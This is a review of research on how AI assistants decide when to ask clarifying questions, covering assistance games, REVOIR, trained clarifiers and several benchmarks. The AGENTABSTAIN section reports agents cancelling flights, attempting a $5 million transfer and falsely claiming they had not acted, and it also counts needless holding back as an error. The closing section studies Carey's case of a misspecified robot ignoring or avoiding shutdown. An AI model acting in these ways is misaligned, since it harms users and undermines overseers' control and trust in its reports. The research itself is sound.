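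The solutions rely on the person teaching the robot through her actions. In one, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich adds nothing on her first turn, because bread or meat would fit the soup too. The robot infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich. In simulations, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person taught this way, even if she made some mistakes. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if she also made mistakes. The only evidence that real people teach this way is a pilot study that the researchers call very preliminary.

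### Planning as if the doubt will soon be gone

Most approximations keep the assistant's belief about the goal but simplify how it plans ahead. Fern and colleagues planned separately for each goal and chose the action with the highest average value under the current belief. This needs only one ordinary plan per goal, but it assumes that the goal will be known from the next step onwards.

That works acceptably for an assistant that learns by watching, but it can fail badly when the assistant can also ask questions. Suppose the dough is ready and waiting a minute loses 0.05. Under every candidate, waiting and then baking the right pie seems to be worth 9.95, while asking and then baking it is worth 9. So the robot waits, still doesn't know the filling, and waits again.

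Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use the same averages to choose actions but value questions separately. Before deployment, the robot learns Q(s, a; θ), the value of each action in each state for many candidate rewards. During the task it considers asking which of two actions the person prefers, and works out

Σ P(y | q) × max_a Σ b_y(θ) × Q(s, a; θ) − max_a Σ b(θ) × Q(s, a; θ)

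It asks the question with the highest result if that result exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts. This follows the paper's definition in words rather than its formula, which takes the maximum separately for each candidate before averaging and would make every question worth zero.

The method overestimates the value of acting, because it calculates values as if the reward will soon be known, and underestimates the value of asking, because it assumes there will be no later questions. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors can offset each other. In the pie example, they lead the robot to delay its question until the right moment, even though it doesn't plan the delay. Before the dough is made, making it is worth 10 under every candidate, so no answer seems useful and the robot starts work. When it has to choose a filling, baking apple is worth only 6, and asking "apple or blueberry?"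 gains 2.4 even if Alice picks at random when she wants cherry, so the robot asks.

The errors don't cancel if Alice is about to leave, because the separate plans ignore her departure, as they did in the simple test for reward-robust actions. The robot also has the waiting problem if it can choose to stand idle. Myers and colleagues assume that people answer instantly, and suggest predicting the value of questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

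In a test of the method, 22 people answered questions about a simulated car on a busy motorway. If the car was stuck behind a slower one, for example, it might ask whether to slow down or overtake.

| Average | Value of information | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

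People also rated this method highest on four other measures, but its lead over asking when uncertain was not statistically significant on any of them.

An earlier method by Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) also chose questions by their expected value. According to Myers and colleagues, it assumed that the robot could move to any state and ask for the best action there. That gives the robot more questions to choose from, but it can rarely move so freely in the middle of a task.

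### Searching a tree of possible futures

Tree search looks further ahead by sampling futures instead of listing them all. In the pie example, the robot samples a filling from its belief about what Alice wants, then simulates a sequence of steps in which Alice acts like someone who wants that filling. It repeats this many times, favouring steps that have gone well but still trying others, and records the average reward after each step.

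The search calculates the value of a question from these averages. If Alice is truthful, the branch where she says "cherry" contains only simulations in which she wants cherry, so baking cherry there always earns 10. The search doesn't need a separate formula for questions or have to assume that the robot will ask only once. But its estimates are rough when there are few simulations, and it can miss a rare candidate such as the almond allergy.

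In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski apply tree search to an assistant that makes suggestions of the form "have you considered this?" The person takes every action herself. The assistant learns about her reward function and biases from whether she follows a suggestion, so a suggestion is both help and a kind of question.

One test was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half of the simulated users were biased against large changes and refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant with one that first asked the user to compare pairs of trips, which it selected by information gain, and then planned the trip itself. They also tested assistants that learned by watching the user. They counted each answer or action by the user as one interaction.

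The advising assistant produced significantly better trips than all these alternatives from 18 interactions onwards. It started slowly because the user had to make every change. A version that could also change the plan directly was ahead from eight interactions onwards.

In the second test, users managed stock for 50 rounds. They earned 124 on average without help and 186 with advice. An automatic planner that knew the true reward earned 188, and an assistant that watched for ten rounds and then took over earned 166. All the users were simulated, and the assistant's model of how they made decisions had the right form. Advice also depends on people rejecting bad suggestions, which real users may not do.

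### AssistanceZero

The largest test of tree search in an assistance game is AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant from Laidlaw and colleagues. It has to help build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. It earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each incorrect change. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment.

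The assistant can't list the plans, so a neural network replaces Bayes' rule. From everything that has happened so far, it predicts which type of block belongs at each location. It also predicts the person's next action, the reward still to come and a good next action for the assistant. Tree search uses these predictions to simulate what would follow from each step. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The assistant plays 64 steps in each of 256 copies of the game, running 100 simulations before each action.
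2. The program stores these steps with others from recent rounds.
3. The network learns to match the actions that the search preferred, and to predict the rewards, the true plans and the person's actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran 500 of these cycles, or about 8 million steps of play, with a program in the person's place. The program combined imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people with a search that kept it working towards the plan. Programs that simply maximized reward predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do.

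PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't plan ahead, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Its best version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so the search was useful mainly for training the network.

The researchers also compared it with two assistants whose training resembled that of language models. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human helper.

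| Assistant | Share of the house that it built | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 245 |
| Predicts the person's actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a helper, so it may be a weak example of its type. The study did not include an assistant that asked about the plan beforehand.

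AssistanceZero cannot ask questions, because neither it nor the person can send messages. It learns from where the person places and breaks blocks. It is therefore strong evidence that an assistant can act and learn at the same time with an enormous number of candidate rewards, but not evidence about when to interrupt someone with a question.

### Learning when to ask by trial and error

Another approach does no planning during the task. The agent practises beforehand on many tasks, loses some reward for each request, and learns when a request is worthwhile. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained an agent to find objects in simulated houses. The agent succeeded only if it reached the specific object the user wanted, such as one particular mug in one particular kitchen.

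At each step, the agent could move, stop, or ask a simulated helper for a description of its location, a description of the goal, or an easier target on the way. Every move or request carried a penalty of 0.01, and the penalty for stopping in the wrong place was the remaining distance to the goal.

| Help | New starting room | New kind of object | New house | Requests per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
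| None | 43% | 16% | 3% | 0 |
| Learned requests | 86% | 78% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Similar requests, partly at random times | 79% | 69% | 13% | 4.7 |
| Goal once, location at every step | 98% | 82% | 9% | 12 |

The agents in the second and third rows made almost the same number of each type of request, so comparing them shows the benefit of timing. Learning when to make the requests added 7 to 10 percentage points. The agent asked about the goal once, at the start, and mostly asked for easier targets in the middle of the task, after it had tried and failed to reach the goal. In familiar houses, asking for the location at every step worked even better, but it took more than twice as many requests.

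This behaviour depends on the penalties. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the penalty for each move and request to 0.5, the agent learned to stop immediately and failed every task.

Singh and colleagues designed Ask4Help to let developers add a policy for requesting help to an existing robot without retraining the robot. In *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns when to ask one fixed question, "Is the target object in view?" *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to language models that also process images.

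A learned policy is quick to run, but it doesn't keep an explicit belief, so an engineer can't see why it asked or change one probability to see what it would do instead. It also depends on the simulated helper it was trained with. If Alice replies more slowly or less accurately than that helper, the policy may ask at the wrong times.

### A guarantee over many tasks

None of these approximations guarantees much about the total reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, does prove a guarantee for a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. Over time, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned.

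The total shortfall below that level grows no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the limit on the average shortfall to about a third of its earlier value. If the person and the assistant share a string of random numbers, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and the same increase in rounds cuts the limit to a tenth. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a fraction better than 63% is computationally intractable.

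The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed method, although the assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods. It doesn't cover questions or performance on a single task. It is also weak in the pie example. If the best joint policies earned 10 per pie, the guaranteed minimum would approach 6.3, barely more than the 6 that the robot gets by always baking apple. The pair may do much better than this minimum.

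### How the methods compare

| Method | Lookahead | Source of the user model | What it can ask | Largest problem tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues | Whole task | Formula for how the person responds to the robot's plan | Nothing; it watches her actions | About 10^10 states |
| Myers and colleagues | One question, then acts as if the reward were known | Noisily rational formula | Which of two actions is better | Motorway driving; pushing a block |
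| *Zero-Shot Assistance* | Tree search | Formula, with biases inferred during the task | Whether the person has considered an action | Day trips from 100 places |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Tree search with learned predictions | Recordings of people, plus planning | Nothing; it watches her actions | More than 10^400 house plans |
| Nguyen and colleagues | None during the task | Simulated helper | Location, goal or an easier target | Object search in unfamiliar houses |
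| Singh and colleagues | None during the task | Expert available in training | General help | Putting a simulated room back in order |

The researchers used different tasks, so their scores don't show which method is best. The test with the most states and the test with the most candidate rewards both involved assistants that only watched. The assistants that asked questions chose them from short lists.

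Tree search could include spoken questions as actions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a language model in an assistance game where each message is an action, which would give the model a reason to ask when a request is unclear. The program that simulates the person would then have to predict what people say as well as what they build, and it couldn't learn what they say from recordings of people building in silence.

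## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

The kitchen robot can calculate the value of every question because it chooses among three fillings. A language-model agent told to "book a flight to London" has no such list. The user might care about the price, the departure time, layovers or something nobody has thought of, and can answer a question in any words. To deal with this, some researchers have the model write a short list of possible intents and calculate the value of each question from that list. Others train a model on practice conversations until it asks useful questions without calculating their value.

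In most of the tests, another language model plays the user. Its instructions include the hidden intent, and it replies at once, however many questions the agent asks. These tests can therefore show whether an agent asks for the right information, but not how much its questions would bother a person.

### REVOIR step by step

REVOIR needs no training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompt a language model to do the following at each turn of a conversation:

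1. List five things the user might mean, and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the belief.
2. Write an answer and score it against each intent. The average score, weighted by the belief, is the value of acting now.
3. Write five possible questions. For each question, imagine how a user with each intent would reply, update the belief, write a new answer and score that.
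4. Subtract a cost for the words that the user would have to read and write. If the best question is still worth more than acting, ask it. Otherwise, act.

One test question was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the model scores only these two films, at 9 and 3, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.75. Asking which film the user means leads to the right answer either way. If we subtract 0.1 for the extra exchange, asking has an expected value of 0.9, so the agent should ask.

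Acting is worth more if the user can correct a wrong answer. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent, here 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If a correction also carries a penalty of 0.1, the expected value of acting is 0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.975, and the agent should answer immediately.

The arithmetic is the same as for the pies, but the inputs are less reliable. An intent with a score of 9 may not be three times as likely as one with a score of 3. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues could instead have used the probabilities that language models assign to text, but those also change with typos and length.

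### Ambiguous questions

REVOIR's first test compared final answers with answers that the user could correct. It used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 questions that each have several valid readings. GPT-4o-mini both simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

The main comparison was with ReAct, a common way of prompting agents in which the model writes a thought and then chooses an action. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and the information-gain version could each use 200 words before the agent's messages were penalized.

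| Method | Questions (answer is final) | Correctness | Questions and corrections (user can correct) | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote of five ReAct attempts | 5.3 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 0.56 |
| Asks until its belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Maximizes information gain | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
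| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| Sees the right answer and rephrases it | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

When the answer was final, REVOIR did no better than ReAct on this model, although it used about six times as much text. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR was about as correct as ReAct with two fewer questions and corrections per conversation. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions scored 0.45 when the answer was final, which is worse than answering directly.

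REVOIR did better on larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it gave more correct answers than every version of ReAct when answers were final. On GPT-5.4-mini, the methods designed to reduce uncertainty came close but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

When it could be corrected, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions at all seven word allowances tested on the small model. The combined number of questions and corrections also fell, except at the tightest allowance, which the researchers used in their main experiments. There it rose from 1.9 to 2.2, because REVOIR already asked so few questions that it had few to cut.

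Volunteers checked the simulated user's verdicts by judging whether the last answer in a conversation would have satisfied them. Their eight sets of responses covered 89 conversations with a clear verdict, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72. But of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, the volunteers would have rejected only eight. Six of the other ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulated one did, which would make acting first riskier than the test suggests.

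In another check, the simulated user answered a fifth of the questions with a useless reply, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR had not allowed for this, but it still gave more correct answers than the other methods when answers were final. This is somewhat reassuring about careless users, though a person who has stopped paying attention may also stop correcting mistakes.

With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat the interactive methods. It often answered several readings of a question at once, and for the Santa question it listed the actors from four versions. Like the mixed-fruit pie, a long list is a hedge that makes asking a question less useful. The grading did not penalize length, so the test can't show whether people would rather read the list or answer a short question.

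### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a model asked fewer questions about ambiguous requests when it reasoned for longer. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

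Asking less can be right when the user can correct the agent's answer. In that case, ReAct agents were told in their prompt that they could answer sooner and adjust, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking. But the ReAct agents also asked little when their answer was final, which made their answers less correct. More reasoning time alone did not lead agents to judge the benefit of a question, so an agent that has to do this may need an explicit step for it, as in REVOIR.

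### Planning breakfast

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the kitchen example. An agent makes breakfast for a user in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. A language model again plays the user, who has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the meal satisfies.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
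| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, a fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example profiles, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer, because for familiar users the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the user's true profile, and it only had to work out which one applied. Without examples, its lead was about 7 points.

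Much of REVOIR's success came from how it represented its beliefs about the user's preferences. Two versions used the same rule for deciding whether to ask. The version that considered complete preference profiles, without examples, satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. The version that kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil", satisfied 49 to 52%. Its prompt also listed areas to think about, including seasoning, side dishes and drinks, which may account for part of the improvement.

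REVOIR was set to ask whenever a question would raise the expected score by as little as 0.05 percentage points. It still stopped after about two questions and scored 7 to 10 points below an agent with full information. It may have stopped too soon because it looks only one question ahead, or because its estimates were wrong.

REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the competing agents could ask during the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues separated the two phases because their one-question calculation is hard to apply when questions and actions alternate. The separation probably put REVOIR at a disadvantage. But their best result comes from asking well-chosen questions up front, so it isn't evidence that an agent can work out when to defer a question.

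### When each question has a fixed penalty

Dong and colleagues also have a language model estimate probabilities and imagine replies, but they subtract a fixed penalty per question. After each imagined reply, they ask the model for a new set of probabilities instead of calculating one by Bayes' rule. They tested the method on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four settings:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, with a reward of 1
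- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose
- shopping online from an incomplete request

Each question carries the same penalty in both guessing games, but a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct guess in the other game, so the agent should ask more questions about the disease. In an example from the paper, it kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Across models, tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

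The table shows its results on the two guessing games with Gemini as the penalty rose. The researchers tried nine settings for the alternatives and report the best one at each penalty.

| Penalty per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

At the highest penalty, the agent would have done better by never asking, which contradicts Dong and colleagues' claim that their method handles high penalties by stopping early. An agent that looks one question ahead with correct probabilities doesn't ask when it should act, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. In a separate check, the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

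The researchers also supplied the possible questions and actions in advance, so their results are about choosing whether to ask a given question. An agent that has to write its own questions may do worse.

### Training a model to ask

Both methods need many calls to a language model before each decision. With training, most of that computation happens in advance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model, called a clarifier, to work alongside an agent. After each tool result, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent.

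In training, the clarifier earns a reward for each question that makes the text of the user's true goal more predictable:

reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

where L is the length of the goal in tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. Silence earns 0. The formula has no penalty for interrupting the user, so a question loses reward only if the exchange makes the goal harder to predict.

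Deng and colleagues instructed the simulated user to give information only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it revealed the goal in reply to a vague question, the clarifier could earn the reward without learning to ask good questions. Real users may be less precise or volunteer information that the clarifier didn't ask for.

They tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, after training it only on shop tasks. They report that the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. Their figures for the five agents average 27.0%, so the gain is 3.4 percentage points. That average gives the 50 airline tasks the same weight as the 115 shop tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points.

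The agent used in most of the experiments succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions and only 18% with the full ones, so missing information caused few of its failures. The clarifier raised its success rate to 17.8%, which left little room for a larger gain. An untrained clarifier with almost five times as many parameters lowered the success rate from 15.4% to 11.9%, so a badly chosen question can do harm even when the simulated user doesn't mind answering.

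Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a related reward in their method, CIGAsk. They compare how likely a model finds the right answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

They use a frozen copy of the model for this, so that the measure doesn't change during training. Measuring the effect on the answer also brings the reward closer to the value of information. If Alice's stated goal mentioned red napkins but the task were to name the right pie, a question about napkins could earn a reward under Deng and colleagues' formula but would earn nothing under this one. Neither formula accounts for the stakes, so a question that prevents an allergic reaction earns no more than one that improves the predictions by the same amount but only prevents a slightly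 worse dessert.

The gain rewards only questions the model asks, so Li and colleagues add a second reward for deciding when to ask. If a request is ambiguous, the model receives 0.3 for asking and -0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it receives -0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. The training data therefore needs labels showing which requests are ambiguous.

They trained models on three sets of questions, about financial tables, written passages and general knowledge, with GPT-4o playing the user. On the financial questions, the larger model's answers scored 0.795 out of 1, up from 0.581 before this training. It asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, compared with 33% and 41% for ReAct. This is clearly more selective, but only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same share, about six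 in ten of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary.

On general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 11% to 51%. Clarification alone may not explain such a large rise, since the simulated user knew the intended question and may have hinted at some of the answers.

| Method | What it optimizes | Cost | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
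| REVOIR | Expected quality of the result, minus a cost for words | No training; about 11,000 to 22,000 tokens per conversation on the small model, against 2,600 for ReAct | Ambiguous questions; breakfast planning |
| Dong and colleagues | Expected task reward, minus a penalty per question | No training; new probabilities for every imagined reply | Guessing games, flights and shopping |
| Deng and colleagues | Probability of the user's true goal | Training on 2,676 steps from conversations, then a small model that checks after each tool call | Simulated customer service |
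| Li and colleagues | Correct answers, informative replies and asking only when a request is ambiguous | About 22 hours on eight H100 chips for the larger model, then no search | Three question-answering datasets |

Nguyen-Hien and Dong and their colleagues let a user or developer change the penalty for asking a question without retraining. The trained models take less computation to use, but their training fixes how readily they ask. That is a serious drawback for an assistant whose users differ widely in how much they mind interruptions.

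### Do agents hold back when they should?

These methods are added to ordinary agents. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 17 language models behave without them. It introduced 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing value in the request, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores 0.

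| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have practically the same overall score, but Gemini more often acts when it shouldn't, and Claude more often holds back when it could have acted. The score counts both errors equally, but a user who loses little from a mistake might prefer Gemini, and one whose agent handles bank transfers might prefer Claude.

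The models were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct. They got about 51% when the request left out a necessary value and 39% when it was ambiguous, the two cases where asking the user would help most. They did worst with conflicting evidence, at 28%.

According to the theory, an agent should be more careful before an action it can't undo, but the models weren't. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated bank account stopped them.

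Agents made many of these mistakes even though they had the information to avoid them. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent saw the problem in a tool's output and carried on. Across all the tasks where agents should have held back, they went ahead without comment in about 20% of runs. In another 18%, they avoided the harmful action but never told the user why. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

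The benchmark has no user, real or simulated, who replies to the agent. An agent passes whether it asks "which account?" or refuses, so a high score doesn't show that it asks good questions or uses the answers. Language models wrote the tasks and judged the agents' final messages, although three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs rated 94 to 98% of them as well designed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the results may not apply to later ones. Newer models in the test were not consistently better. Successive Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

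### Tasks with information removed

Other benchmarks start with a complete task and remove something the agent needs. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Sehwag, 2026) contains 285 such tasks, drawn from the same three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used to study the timing of answers. It removes the same four types of information, and can vary how much it removes.

A missing detail doesn't always matter, so Pu and colleagues run agents on each task, compare how the attempts end, and label the detail as critical to the outcome, leading to different outcomes, or harmless. Labels based on outcomes reflect the value of information better than a language model's judgment of whether the request looks ambiguous. But they depend on which agents the researchers ran, since a more capable agent might find the missing detail by itself.

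In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), trained annotators remove or obscure three to five pieces of critical information from a single programming task or database query. The agent can question a tool that stands in for a person, but the tool returns a missing fact only if the question is directly about it. A helpful colleague might answer a general question such as "is there anything else I should know?" with all the missing facts, but the tool returns none of them.

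Requests with several missing facts, like the street and house number in the delivery example, are also hard for methods that look only one question ahead. If a program needs three missing facts before it will run, an agent that evaluates questions one at a time may see no value in the first answer and start work without asking anything.

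## When the assistant's model of the person is wrong

The robot estimates the value of a question from a list of fillings Alice might want, a probability for each, and a rule for how she answers. If any of these is wrong, the robot may skip a question it needed to ask, and its own calculations won't reveal the mistake.

### Overconfidence

Suppose the right probability for apple is 0.5, but the robot puts it at 0.99. It then values full knowledge at 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 instead of 4, so no question seems worth the penalty of 1. It bakes an apple pie, expecting to earn 9.92, but earns 6 on average, whereas asking would have earned 9.

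Underconfidence does less harm. A robot that assigns 0.5 when 0.99 is right asks an unnecessary question and earns 9 instead of 9.92, but after a few pies it learns from Alice's answers that she nearly always wants apple. An overconfident robot doesn't ask, so it can stay overconfident. One remedy is to ask a few questions at random, even when they seem worthless. If Alice's choice varies from day to day and she wants apple half the time, she would answer "apple" to all of five such questions only about 3% of the time, compared with 95% if 0.99 were right.

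Overconfidence also makes the assistant underestimate how often it will be corrected. In REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the assistant expects fewer corrections the surer it is of the user's intent. If it is 99% sure, it expects to be wrong once in a hundred times, though Alice may have to correct it every other time. This matters little if she only has to make it swap two jars, but a lot if the pie is already in the oven.

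### A preference that is not on the list

Now suppose Alice wants rhubarb, which the robot has never considered. It asks her to choose between apple, blueberry and cherry. All three would disappoint her equally, so she names one at random. If the robot assumes that she answers reliably (β = 1), it becomes about 99.9% sure that she wants whichever fruit she named.

De Peuter and Kaski saw something similar in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistants worked with a sample of possible reward functions that did not cover the whole range. Late in the task, the assistants had little uncertainty left, but their estimates of the reward were still far off.

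An incomplete list of possible goals also makes reward-robust actions less reliable. Making the dough first works for all three fillings, but it is the wrong first step if Alice's guest can't eat wheat.

Contradictory answers can reveal the problem. Under the robot's model, Alice should name a different fruit when asked again less than once in 700 times. If she is choosing at random, she will do so two times in three. A robot that only applies Bayes' rule would treat one of the answers as a slip and keep dividing the probability among the same three fillings. A robot that also checks how well its best candidate predicts her answers could notice that something is missing and ask an open question, such as "what would you like?"

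### Misreading the answers

Suppose Alice wants cherry but says "apple" because she can see apples on the counter and doesn't want to be a nuisance. With β at 0.25, the robot raises its probability for apple from 0.5 to 0.88. It now estimates that full knowledge is worth 0.95, just below the penalty for another question, so it stops asking and bakes the wrong pie. Asking again wouldn't help, since a second polite "apple" would raise the probability to 0.98.

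An assistant can learn a person's biases from their behaviour. In De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip test, an assistant that inferred which users were biased against large changes did better than one that assumed all users had this bias and one that assumed none did. But its designers had told it which bias to look for, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test an assistant whose model of the person had the wrong form.

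More evidence may not correct the assistant's model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot always separate what a person wants from the biases that affect her choices. Alice may say "apple" every time because she loves apples or because she is being polite.

### An error in the reward function

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot that is unsure of its reward has a reason to let a person switch it off, because her order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this argument depends on the robot having the right model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.)

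In Carey's example, a hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ (2 or −50), and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot decides which to take. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ (2 or 54).

A robot with the sign error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. Learning that θ is 1 only makes the action look better to the robot. The robot would value any question about θ at zero, because neither answer would change what it does. In 5% of games the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative even if the person gives perfect advice.

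An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the switch overrides the robot's choice, the person can recommend the safe action and switch the robot off when it disobeys. She then gets 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by avoiding the switch, the faulty version does so and the average is negative again.

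*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot in an assistance game obeys an order to shut down. The conditions include the person never giving the order unnecessarily and the robot knowing everything she has observed. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the reward function, the starting probabilities or the list of actions is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the task reward, with safety rewards that always take priority.

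### How far a broader belief helps

One reply to Carey is that the robot should allow for a sign error. Suppose it gives this a 1% probability, and the person gives the wrong order once in 200 times. She is then 199 times as likely to order a shutdown if the risky action is really worth −50 as she is if it isn't. After she gives that order, the robot puts the chance that the action is worth −50 at one half. It expects to lose about 11 by carrying on, so it shuts down.

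If it had started at 0.5% and treated her mistakes as independent, it would have ignored the first order and obeyed the second, but if it had started at zero, it would never have obeyed. A broad belief and continued updating therefore deal well with errors that someone thought to include, even at a low probability.

Carey objects that exact Bayesian reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers have to use approximations, which may contain errors of their own.

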